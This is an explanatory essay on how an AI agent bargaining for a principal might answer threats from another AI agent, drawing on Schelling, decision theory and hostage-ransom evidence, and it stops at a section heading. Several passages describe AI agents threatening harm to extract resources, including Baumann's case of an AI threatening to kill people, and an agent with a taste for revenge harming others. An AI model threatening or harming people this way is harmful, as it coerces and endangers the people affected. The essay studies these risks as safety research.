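# How an AI agent should bargain when another AI threatens the people it acts for

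## What is the defending agent's problem when the people it acts for are threatened?

An AI agent is software that makes decisions and acts for someone without asking at each step. When two agents that serve different people meet, they often have to bargain over a price, a deadline or the use of something both sides want. Most of this bargaining is ordinary, but an agent can also threaten to harm the people the other agent serves unless it gets what it demands. The other agent then has to decide how to respond on their behalf. Economists and strategists worked out much of the theory about how to respond in the 1950s, with wage disputes, price wars and nuclear deterrence in mind. AI researchers have taken it up because they expect AI systems to deal with one another more and more.

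The defending agent is an AI agent that bargains for its principal, the person or group it acts for, when that principal is threatened. The threatener is whoever makes the threat, usually another AI agent in the cases that matter here. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-generating systems that drive many current agents). Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements disparaging Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, which would cost her $100 and leave Bob worse off.

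Bob's agent therefore has to weigh both the threat in front of it and how its way of responding affects whether anyone threatens Bob at all.

### What counts as a threat

A threat is a promise to do harm unless the other side meets a demand, when doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off, or at least no better off. This condition is central to the economist Thomas Schelling's account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), in which a threatener asserts that it will do something it would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes.

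A threat is different from a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving what Schelling calls a "warning", because he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A defending agent's reputation for firmness may discourage threats, since a threatener has no use for the harm itself, but it won't deter an act that the other side would carry out for its own reasons.

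Trade offers are harder to distinguish from threats because both can take the same grammatical form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life", and from the company it might be an offer that saves the customer. The usual test compares the proposed outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is the situation the recipient would be in if nobody had made the proposal. A passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so the robber's "keep it and I hurt you" would leave her worse off than the baseline and is a threat. A customer who declines a holiday package goes without a holiday, as he would have if the salesman had never spoken, so the salesman has made an offer.

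The test depends on the baseline, and in some cases people disagree about what the baseline is. In the standard example, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal looks like an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, since it leaves him no worse off, but it is a threat if the baseline is what anyone owes him, which is not to beat him at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion later writers treat as the starting point, asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. David Zimmerman looks at what the recipient would face without the proposer's interference. On his view, an employer who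 offers starvation wages on an island is coercing the workers if he has also stopped them from building boats.

Similar disputes could arise between AI agents. Suppose one agent runs a data service that a firm depends on, and says it will cut the firm off unless the firm pays a higher fee. If the firm's contract guarantees the old fee, this is a threat. If the contract has run out, it is probably a hard offer, unless the agent has also been blocking rival suppliers, in which case Zimmerman's test points towards coercion. A defending agent that picks the wrong baseline can pay extortion thinking it is an ordinary price, or turn down a deal that its principal needed. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks it is "quite difficult" to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, and suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst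 outcomes from AI.

Lawful enforcement can also have the structure of a threat. A tax office might threaten to pursue a debtor even when doing so would cost more than it recovers. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion works, considers a baseline of what each party would do if it were simply pursuing its own interest. Under that baseline, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency count as extortion. To avoid this result, the essay asks whether the average person is better off because the practice exists. Most people gain from a rescue law and lose from extortion. Wertheimer's baseline gives a more direct answer in the tax case, since a debtor who pays a lawful fine is no worse off than he ought to be. However, the encyclopedia notes that accounts of this type have trouble with the idea of justified coercion in general. Both answers require a judgement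 about law or morality that cannot be derived from payoffs alone. An agent with a rule against giving in to threats needs that judgement too, or it will refuse to pay lawful fines on its principal's behalf.

A defending agent needs to consider threats that the target refuses, because these are often the ones that do the most damage. Nozick held that coercion has taken place only if the target complies, and according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, most later philosophers agree. That definition may be right for deciding whether someone acted freely, but it is the wrong focus for the agent because it excludes refused threats.

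### The game and its payoffs

Suppose Alice's agent demands 30 from Bob's agent. It has committed itself to doing Bob 100 of harm if Bob's agent refuses, which would cost Alice 10. The units can be thousands of dollars, with the harm measured by what Bob would pay to avoid it. This is a threat on any of the baselines above, because Bob does not normally suffer the harm, he has a right not to suffer it, and Alice's agent would have no reason to spend 10 on it if it could not extract anything from Bob.

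The game has four steps. First, Alice's agent learns the policy of Bob's agent, which is its rule for which demands it meets and which it refuses. Alice's agent might learn this from a public statement, past behaviour or, with software, the program itself. Second, Alice's agent decides whether to threaten. A responsive threatener goes ahead only if it expects to gain, given that policy. Third, Bob's agent yields or refuses. Fourth, if Bob's agent refuses, Alice's agent carries out the threat or backs down.

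| Ending | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's agent yields | +30 | −30 |
| Bob's agent refuses, Alice's agent executes the threat | −10 | −100 |
| Bob's agent refuses, Alice's agent backs down | 0 | 0 |

The last row can occur only if Alice's agent was bluffing or finds a way out of its commitment, and the row's figures exclude any damage to that agent's reputation. Yielding only moves 30 from Bob to Alice, whereas carrying out the threat destroys 110 and benefits nobody.

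Older models leave out the first step or fold it into the players' expectations. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he had given in 1959, used a table in which the victim either resists or complies and the threatener either accepts the result or punishes. The first step should be explicit because timing matters so much. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that the time to show obstinacy is before the other side commits itself. After that, being stubborn only makes the harm certain. But knowing the policy in advance does not settle who wins. If each agent can read the other's program perfectly, Alice's agent may see that Bob's will refuse, and so make no threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that Bob's agent sees that Alice's will follow through, and gives in.

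If Bob's agent considers only the current encounter and believes the threat, it yields, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. One reason targets sometimes refuse is that threateners misjudge how much they can demand. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that chooses the size of its demand without knowing how much the target is willing to endure. A larger demand gains more if it succeeds but is more likely to be refused. His opening example is the Soviet campaign against Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad without fighting a war. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point asking about islands on a map one by one. Finland refused, the Soviet Union attacked, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died before Finland sued for peace and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded.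 Sechser concludes that both sides overestimated their bargaining positions.

### Why a threatener binds itself to something costly

So far Alice's agent has been bound to carry out its threat. If it were free to choose, it would back down after a refusal, because Alice would lose 10 and gain nothing if it carried out the threat. Bob's agent can work this out, so it would refuse. Alice's agent can predict that refusal, so it has no reason to make the threat.

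A threat's credibility is how strongly the target believes it will be carried out after a refusal. A threat can work without being fully credible. If Bob's agent believes the threat will be carried out with probability *q*, Bob loses 100*q* on average if the agent refuses and a certain 30 if it yields. In a single encounter, he therefore loses less on average by yielding whenever *q* is above 0.3.

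To make a threat credible, a threatener has to change its own incentives in a way the target can see. Schelling's 1956 essay gives the example of a house sale in which the seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Alice's agent could do the same by posting a deposit of 15 that it loses if it fails to act on its threat. If Bob's agent refuses, carrying out the threat costs 10 and backing down costs 15, so Alice's agent carries it out. If Bob's agent yields, Alice gets the deposit back.

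Schelling defined a commitment of this kind as a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice, which leaves the last decision with the other side. Ellsberg listed four techniques a threatener can use. It can put up forfeits, bind itself irrevocably, make the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational (or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was).

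Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, and Slantchev (2014) argues the same in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence. If Alice would lose 200 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, Bob's agent would still face a choice between losing 30 and losing 100, provided that it believed the commitment. Alice's larger loss affects Bob's choice only by making the commitment harder to believe. Schelling also concluded that a threatener has little reason to keep the harm in proportion to the demand, as long as the threat remains believable, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out.

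The arrangement is worst when Bob's agent refuses, because the threat then has no purpose left and both sides would gain if Alice's agent could drop it. They may be unable to arrange this, because a careful threatener will have closed any way out that Bob's agent could see beforehand, since it would have weakened the threat. In the house sale, the seller could try paying the third party to cancel the bet, but with a program that executes automatically, there might be nobody to pay.

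### What Bob stands to lose

Bob can lose resources. The table sets this loss at 30, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in can do much more harm than the loss of what was demanded, because others learn that Bob's agent pays. Baumann adds that the money may make a malicious agent more powerful.

Bob can also suffer the threatened harm, which is the loss of 100. Baumann treats this as a separate problem from the loss of resources, which is useful because fixing one may not fix the other. For example, an agent that always pays prevents threats from being carried out, at least while Bob can afford it, but uses up his money. Refusing every time saves his money but exposes him to the harm whenever a threatener misjudges the agent.

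A counterthreat can also widen the conflict. Suppose Bob's agent has committed to responding to any execution of the threat by reducing Alice's payoff by 40, which also reduces Bob's by a further 20. Execution now leaves Alice at −50 and Bob at −120. *Factors of extortion scenarios* works through a similar case and treats the counterthreat as adding to what the threatener risks, which ought to discourage the threatener. If the threat is carried out anyway, both sides end up worse off than if Bob's agent had simply refused, and each has a new reason to retaliate.

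### Acting for other people

In the classic theory of bargaining, Schelling described two ways that using a representative changes a negotiation. The representative may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or the representative may have its own interests. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

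An AI agent can have both features, and both can work against the person it serves. If Bob cannot change his agent's policy during a negotiation, the policy is more believable, but he also cannot call off a refusal that is about to bring him 100 of harm. If he keeps any power to overrule the agent, Alice's agent has a reason to pressure him directly. The agent's interests may also differ from Bob's. Schelling remarked that some negotiators are rewarded more for reaching an agreement than for its terms, and an AI agent trained to close deals would likewise lean towards paying. One that its developers graded on money kept would lean towards refusing, because its score would not count the 100 of harm.

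The main difference between the defending agent and a person who defies a threat against himself is that the agent makes the choice and holds the commitment, but Bob suffers the harm if the agent has judged wrongly. The harm need not be financial. Baumann considers an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what people care about. Another AI that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate human preferences, such as killing people.

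When the principal is a group, the agent may also be choosing who gets hurt. Schelling's 1980 book has a comparable case involving only people. A man with six bullets in his gun holds up twenty people, who can overpower him if they are willing to lose six and can decide which six. Suppose fourteen of them can force the other six to the front. If the gunman sees this, he surrenders, and even the six benefit from having been unable to refuse. If he does not see or believe it, he shoots the six.

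## When does a commitment never to yield protect people, and when does it get them hurt?

Suppose Bob's agent never pays, and Alice's agent knows this before it decides whether to threaten. A threat would gain Alice nothing, and her agent would have to carry it out, leaving her 10 worse off. She does better if it never makes the threat. Bob then keeps his 30 and is unharmed, and his agent never has to refuse a demand.

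Bob's agent can deter a threat even if Alice's agent isn't certain it will refuse. If Alice's agent believes that refusal has probability *r*, a threat gains Alice 30 with probability 1 − *r* and loses her 10 with probability *r*. Her average gain is 30 − 40*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 0.75. This threshold depends on how much Alice loses if her agent carries out the threat. If she would lose only 1, her agent would go ahead unless it thought refusal was at least 97% likely. Threats are therefore harder to deter when the threatener loses little by carrying them out, and a software agent can do some kinds of harm, such as publishing stolen files, with almost no loss.

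A policy of refusal deters a threatener only if the threatener learns of it before committing to carry out the threat, and believes it. The threatener must also respond to incentives, so that the prospect of losing 10 and gaining nothing discourages it.

Economists found similar conditions when they studied hostage-taking. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to pledge in advance not to negotiate. According to Sandler and Arce's summary in *Terrorism & game theory* (2003), the pledge works if terrorists find it credible, if they gain only when a negotiation succeeds, if neither side lacks relevant information, and if the government spends enough on security to stop hostage-takers from capturing anyone. They consider each of these assumptions doubtful in practice.

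### How many threateners can ignore the policy before refusing costs more than paying

Some threateners will threaten Bob regardless of his agent's policy and carry out the threat if the agent refuses. Let *e* be the share of threateners who do this. The others are responsive, meaning they threaten only if they expect to gain.

Suppose first that Bob's agent always pays, and that every agent it meets takes advantage of this. Bob then loses 30 per encounter. If his agent always refuses instead, the responsive threateners leave him alone and the rest, a fraction *e*, do him 100 of harm each, so he loses 100*e* per encounter on average. Refusing is better when *e* is below 0.3. If one threatener in ten ignores the policy, Bob loses 10 on average by refusing. If half do, he loses 50, and he would have been better off with an agent that paid. An agent can also yield some of the time, but these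 two policies are the simplest to compare.

The calculation assumes that every agent would threaten a payer. If only one in five of the agents Bob deals with would threaten him if his agent always paid, paying would cost an average of 6 per encounter. Refusing would then be better only if fewer than 6 in every 100 agents would threaten him even if his agent always refused. The figure of 0.3 is therefore a share of the agents that would threaten a payer, which may be a minority of the agents Bob meets.

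Two other considerations favour refusal. A threatener that will do the harm even after Bob pays doesn't count towards *e*, because paying wouldn't prevent the harm. An agent known to pay may also face larger demands. In Sechser's model, coercers ask for less when they believe the target is resolute, because they want to avoid a refusal. If threateners would demand 60 from an agent that always pays, the break-even share doubles to 0.6.

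In general, the break-even share is the demand divided by the harm. If the demand stays at 30 and the harm grows, refusing is better than yielding only if a smaller share of threateners ignore the refusal.

| Harm to Bob if his agent refuses | Share of threateners ignoring the policy at which refusing and paying cost the same |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 300 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% |

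*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case with an even lower threshold, called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900, which is slightly less than paying. Once her error rate passes 0.1%, paying is cheaper. If she predicts correctly 99.8% of the time, refusing costs an average of $2,000, so paying is the better policy.

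The same calculation applies to threats to life. If Bob values preventing a death at $10 million, refusing a demand for $30,000 is the worse policy once more than three in a thousand threateners ignore that policy. Bob's agent would find it very hard to establish that the share is so low. After a hundred encounters without a death, the true share could easily be 0.1%, which favours refusing, or 1%, which favours paying. Evidence on how often threateners carry out their threats against people who refuse comes mostly from kidnapping and ransomware, where the stakes and the threateners may be quite different.

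A threatener can also threaten worse harm while making the same demand. This doesn't help it against an agent that will refuse anyway, but it gives Bob, or whoever set the policy, a stronger reason to abandon the policy. The averages also hide rare, large losses. When *e* is 0.1, an average loss of 10 means that Bob usually loses nothing and occasionally loses 100. If the harm is his death, he can't benefit from his agent's firmness in later encounters.

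### Reputation and the chain-store game

In any single encounter with a believable threat, Bob loses less by paying than by refusing, so the case for refusing depends on effects beyond that decision.

The most familiar of these effects is reputation. Refusing costs Bob 70 more than paying, and each later threat he deters by refusing saves him 30. Reputation alone therefore justifies refusing only if doing so prevents at least three later threats.

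The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this argument is weaker than it looks. In his game, a chain has shops in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. A price war in an early town seems worthwhile if it scares off later rivals. But in the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last rival, and the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would fight the early rivals anyway.

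Bob's agent has the same problem if it faces twenty threateners in turn and they all know that, at each step, it does whatever is best for Bob from then on. It would pay the last one, because there would be no later threateners to deter. The nineteenth can work out that the agent would pay it too, since refusing wouldn't deter the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to every threatener before it.

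David Kreps and Robert Wilson found a way out of the paradox in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Suppose rivals think there is a small chance that the chain will always fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals anticipate this, so in a long enough series most of them stay out until near the end. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) builds on later models that apply this idea to a single negotiation. The longer one side holds out, the more the other suspects that it will never give in.

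It would be easy to make a threatener slightly unsure whether an AI agent would ever pay, since developers could build some agents that never do. An agent may also have no known last encounter, so the threatener can't reason backward from a final encounter in which the agent would have no reputation left to protect. If thousands of people use copies of the same agent, they all share its reputation. Refusing to pay on Bob's behalf then helps protect the other users, but Bob alone suffers the harm if the threatener carries out its threat.

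### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

An agent's reputation for refusing threats depends on threateners having seen or heard about earlier refusals. A threatener that can examine the agent's program might predict a refusal without that history. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares this kind of prediction to judging people by their reputation, because in both cases the other party acts on a model of how someone makes decisions.

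*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that an agent should choose policies instead of individual acts because others may be able to predict what it will do. Suppose a blackmailer can predict two agents, one that would pay and one that would refuse. She blackmails the first and leaves the second alone, so anyone building an agent for this situation should build one that refuses. A decision theory that works this way is called "updateless" because the agent picks the best policy before it takes account of what it has observed, and follows that policy even after a threat has arrived.

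Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same answer by changing how an agent compares its options. Under causal decision theory, the most popular standard account, an agent considers what each act would cause from now on. In the mechanical blackmail case, the program is already running, so the agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Under functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or the other. A blackmailer who can predict that answer will start the program if the agent would pay, but almost never if it would refuse. The agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the blackmail letter.

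Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that, before any blackmail took place, an agent following causal decision theory would pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse. It can see the value of being an agent that refuses, but it can't become one without some way of binding itself.

### Is it irrational to refuse once the threat has been made?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, thinks its advice is "insane" in cases like blackmail. His *On Functional Decision Theory* imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin the victim's life. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but has made a mistake this time, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed, but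 in his view that is irrelevant because this victim is already being blackmailed.

Other philosophers have separated the question of what kind of agent to be from that of how to act. Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) retells his story of a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational and begs the robber to go ahead, so the robber's threats no longer work.

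David Gauthier went further, arguing that if intending an act brings the best results, both the intention and the act are rational, even if the act itself makes things worse. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out this argument in connection with nuclear deterrence. Applied to Bob's agent, the argument implies that if adopting a policy of refusal was rational, then refusing is rational too.

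In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Parfit concludes that it may be rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it once doing so has become plainly self-destructive.

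William MacAskill's objection is more general. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the best outcome. He then describes a choice between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the chooser would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, since someone who reliably chose it would almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill finds it absurd to recommend this to someone who knows that the bomb is there.

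Defenders of the theory reply that a policy should be judged by its results in all the cases it might apply to, weighted by how likely each case was at the start. Almost everyone who follows the left-box policy saves $100 and never sees a bomb. On this view, objecting to the policy because one person burns is like calling a very good bet foolish because it lost. Some also argue that an agent facing a predictor can't be sure the threat is real. The predictor may be running a simulation to find out what the agent would do, and if the agent is inside it, refusing prevents the real threat.

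*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a forum post, answers Schwarz by appealing to expected value. Suppose a threatener predicts the policy of Bob's agent correctly with probability *a*, so it threatens the agent with probability *a* if the policy is to pay and 1 − *a* if the policy is to refuse. Paying costs Bob 30*a* on average and refusing costs him 100(1 − *a*), so refusing is better once *a* is above about 0.77. In Schwarz's own example, the predictions are far more accurate than that, but ruin is also far worse relative to the $1 payment, so the answer depends on exactly how rare mistakes are.

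Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should take such effects into account. He denies that they favour functional decision theory in particular, because the best design depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone punished agents for using functional decision theory, for example, a sensible engineer wouldn't build one that used it. Schwarz would prefer to give an ordinary agent different desires. A person with enough pride would rather suffer than submit to a blackmailer, so refusing is rational for that person even under causal decision theory. Giving an AI agent such desires could be dangerous, since one with a taste for revenge might harm others when its principal had nothing to gain.

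The people designing Bob's agent don't have to settle all of this dispute. Parfit and Schwarz agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that being known to refuse can reduce the number of threats. They disagree about what to do when a threat arrives anyway, which is when Bob gets hurt. If his agent can reconsider then and would decide to pay, a threatener that can predict this has a reason to threaten. An agent that can't reconsider will sometimes bring a harm of 100 on Bob that paying 30 would have prevented. Schwarz's example also assumes that the victim will never face another case like it. An agent that runs in many copies can rarely assume this, so even on his view it will often have an ordinary reputational reason to refuse. That reason matters less to Bob when most of the benefit goes to other people.

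### How a policy of refusal fails

A policy can't deter a threatener that doesn't know about it. Announcing the policy isn't enough, because Bob would want threateners to believe that his agent refuses even if it doesn't. Sechser observes that national leaders have the same reason to exaggerate their resolve, so their opponents can't simply take them at their word. A threatener may also predict what an agent will do without examining it. MacAskill notes that someone could predict people's choices from their nationality if Scots and English people tended to choose differently. Alice's agent might reason that most commercial agents pay, and threaten Bob's without checking whether it is an exception.

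Refusing to pay can be the wrong policy if enough threateners don't know about it. Suppose one threatener in ten would ignore the policy even if it knew about it, and a third of the others never learn of it. Together they are 40% of threateners, so refusing costs Bob 40 per encounter on average, compared with 30 for paying. If his agent could prove its policy to every threatener, the average cost of refusing would fall to 10. However, some threateners might avoid looking at the proof and bind themselves first so that it couldn't affect them. This can lead to a race between the two sides to commit.

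A threatener may also understand the policy and go ahead because it doesn't mind being refused. Sandler and Arce point out that a fanatical group can gain from a failed hostage-taking, since it may win publicity or create martyrs. If Alice gained 5 from carrying out the threat instead of losing 10, her agent would threaten even an agent that was certain to refuse. A malfunctioning AI could do the same even if nobody benefited, for instance because it misread the policy or a fault in its program triggered the harm.

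Refusal is also a weak defence against an opponent that can take what it wants by force, as Finland found in 1939. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that leaders sometimes go to war because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that coercing the other side would take too much effort. A reputation for never yielding could therefore persuade a strong opponent to attack without making a threat first.

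Bob's agent may also refuse a lawful demand. Suppose Bob owes Alice 30, and her agent says it will take him to court. Alice would gain from going to court, so a policy of refusal doesn't discourage her. If the case costs Bob 20 in legal fees, he loses 50 instead of 30. Ekmekci and Zhang model this problem with two sides that may or may not have justified claims, and a court or a war that can settle the matter if they fail to agree. They treat a defence alliance as a commitment to resist any ultimatum. This commitment deters aggressors with unjustified claims, who would be bluffing, but it can increase conflict with those whose claims are justified. In the model, it may help a defender whose claim others doubt, but it hurts one whose claim they already believe. In practice, most such disputes are resolved before trial, and Ekmekci and Zhang cite a figure of 97% for civil lawsuits. An agent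 that treated every legal demand as extortion would give up the chance to settle cheaply.

The commitment can also break under pressure. Governments that promised never to deal with hostage-takers have dealt with them when the hostages mattered enough. Sandler and Arce cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren taken hostage at Maalot in 1974. A government makes its promise before it knows who the hostages will be, and may regret it when it finds out. Sandler and Arce think it would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in to make it keep the promise.

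A commitment that breaks occasionally can be much worse for Bob than paying every time. Suppose his agent gives in to 30% of threats and refuses the rest. Alice's agent then has a reason to threaten, because each threat gains her an average of 9 from Bob's payments and loses her an average of 7 from his agent's refusals. Bob loses 79 per encounter on average, compared with 30 if his agent always paid. Software may keep to its instructions more reliably than a government does, but this helps only if the people in charge of the software also keep to the commitment. If the agent's developer can change the policy after a public outcry, for example, threateners will take that into account.

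Some of these failures are easier to catch if the agent is willing to talk. Spector (2003), in *Negotiating with Villains Revisited*, argues that refusing to negotiate with terrorists is likely to lead to more deaths than negotiating, despite the risks of dealing with them. He advises governments to look into what a group wants and intends, in case that offers a way to begin negotiations. Bob's agent could make similar inquiries while still refusing to pay under threat, and might discover that Alice's agent had malfunctioned or that the debt was real. But Alice's agent may take the conversation as a sign that Bob's will eventually pay. If it then puts the chance of refusal below 0.75, the policy no longer deters it.

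## What do ransom and hostage policies show about refusing to pay?

Governments, companies and families have dealt with kidnappers for centuries, and some have tried to commit themselves to refusing ransom demands. Their record is the closest we have to field evidence on how Bob would fare if his agent never paid. The main difference from Bob's case is that a kidnapper seizes someone before making a demand. Refusing to pay might discourage later kidnappings, but it could also get current hostages killed. A study that measures only one of these effects can't show whether the policy is worth having.

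### A policy of refusal with many exceptions

The United States has the best-known policy of refusal. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about this at a press conference, President Nixon said that his government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news, and hours later they murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), who has worked on hostage cases since the early 1970s, mostly for the research organisation RAND, explains in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Nixon's answer to one question became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

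The policy covers only what the US government gives to terrorists. Families and employers can pay ransoms, and other governments can make concessions to free Americans. In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Washington promised only that it would not retaliate against Lebanon. Israel released some prisoners during the talks, saying their release was unrelated, and released 700 more once the last hostages were free. The Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran broke even this narrow policy. According to Jenkins, the captors in Lebanon took new hostages while releasing earlier ones, so they always had more to trade.

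These exceptions make the policy hard to study. A gang that holds an American may reasonably expect money from someone, even if it believes everything the government says. Some terrorists have also assumed that rescues and escapes were payments in disguise. Researchers who compare countries that pay with countries that refuse are therefore partly comparing the policies that governments announce.

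### Are there fewer kidnappings when governments refuse?

The simplest test is whether kidnappings of Americans fell after 1973, and they didn't. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even though the data for 1993 are missing. The number then dropped to 48 in the 2000s. The average is only about eight cases a year, so a few active groups in one country can change the whole pattern.

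Many of the kidnappers had no reason to care about the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs that would take a ransom from anyone. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out another 18 and probably didn't understand the policy. Together, these two categories account for 38% of the kidnappings.

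A steady number of kidnappings doesn't prove that refusal failed, because there might have been more without it. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate how many more. They sorted countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can jump at certain dates and depends on whether kidnappers have won concessions. They estimated that concessions encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and between 26% and 57% more in 1978–2013. They credit the American and British policy with avoiding an 87% increase from 2001 to 2013.

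This is the strongest evidence that refusal deters, but it has several weaknesses. Eight of the ten paying countries were also in the European Union, so two of the three groups overlap heavily. The groups also behaved more alike than their reputations suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of cases involving Americans, 10% of those involving Britons and 24% of those involving citizens of the paying countries. The true gap may be wider, since several European governments deny paying ransoms that journalists have reported. Concessions and kidnappings could also rise together without one causing the other, because kidnappers who become more skilled will probably take more hostages and win more concessions.

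Two other studies found no sign that kidnappers choose victims by their government's policy. Jenkins describes one from 2015 by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. They concluded that jihadist groups mostly take whoever they happen to come across. France had a reputation for paying, but they found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens. The other study, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, covers 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest numbers came from the United States (225), Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). Of these four countries, only the United States and Britain refuse to pay.

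These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were at risk. If there were three times as many Americans as French people in the places where kidnappers operate, and kidnappers ignored nationality, 143 French hostages would imply about 429 American ones. The actual figure of 225 would then suggest that refusal deters strongly. If equal numbers were at risk, the same figure would suggest that refusal doesn't deter at all. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but the number of people at risk changes too. Jenkins points out that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers took a number of hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

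Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing discourages it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". Brazil is his clearest example. In September 1969, its government released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized the German ambassador and got 40 prisoners released, and in December 1970 they seized the Swiss ambassador and got 70. Uruguay refused such demands, but kidnappings continued there, many of them for publicity and with no demand.

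By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in both countries and in Argentina, despite their different policies. RAND's early research attributed the decline mainly to governments destroying the groups responsible, often by brutal methods. Ransom kidnapping stayed rare in the United States, where families routinely paid but the police usually caught the kidnappers. If arrests matter this much, anyone who compares ransom policies without accounting for policing could credit refusal with a decline it didn't cause.

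Refusal can also move kidnappings from one group of victims to another. When Argentina's government refused to give in, guerrillas turned to kidnapping company executives, whose employers paid. Demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A study that counted only kidnapped government officials would have found that the policy worked. Similarly, if Bob's agent refused and Carol's agent gave in, Alice's agent might threaten Carol instead.

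### What happens to the people already held

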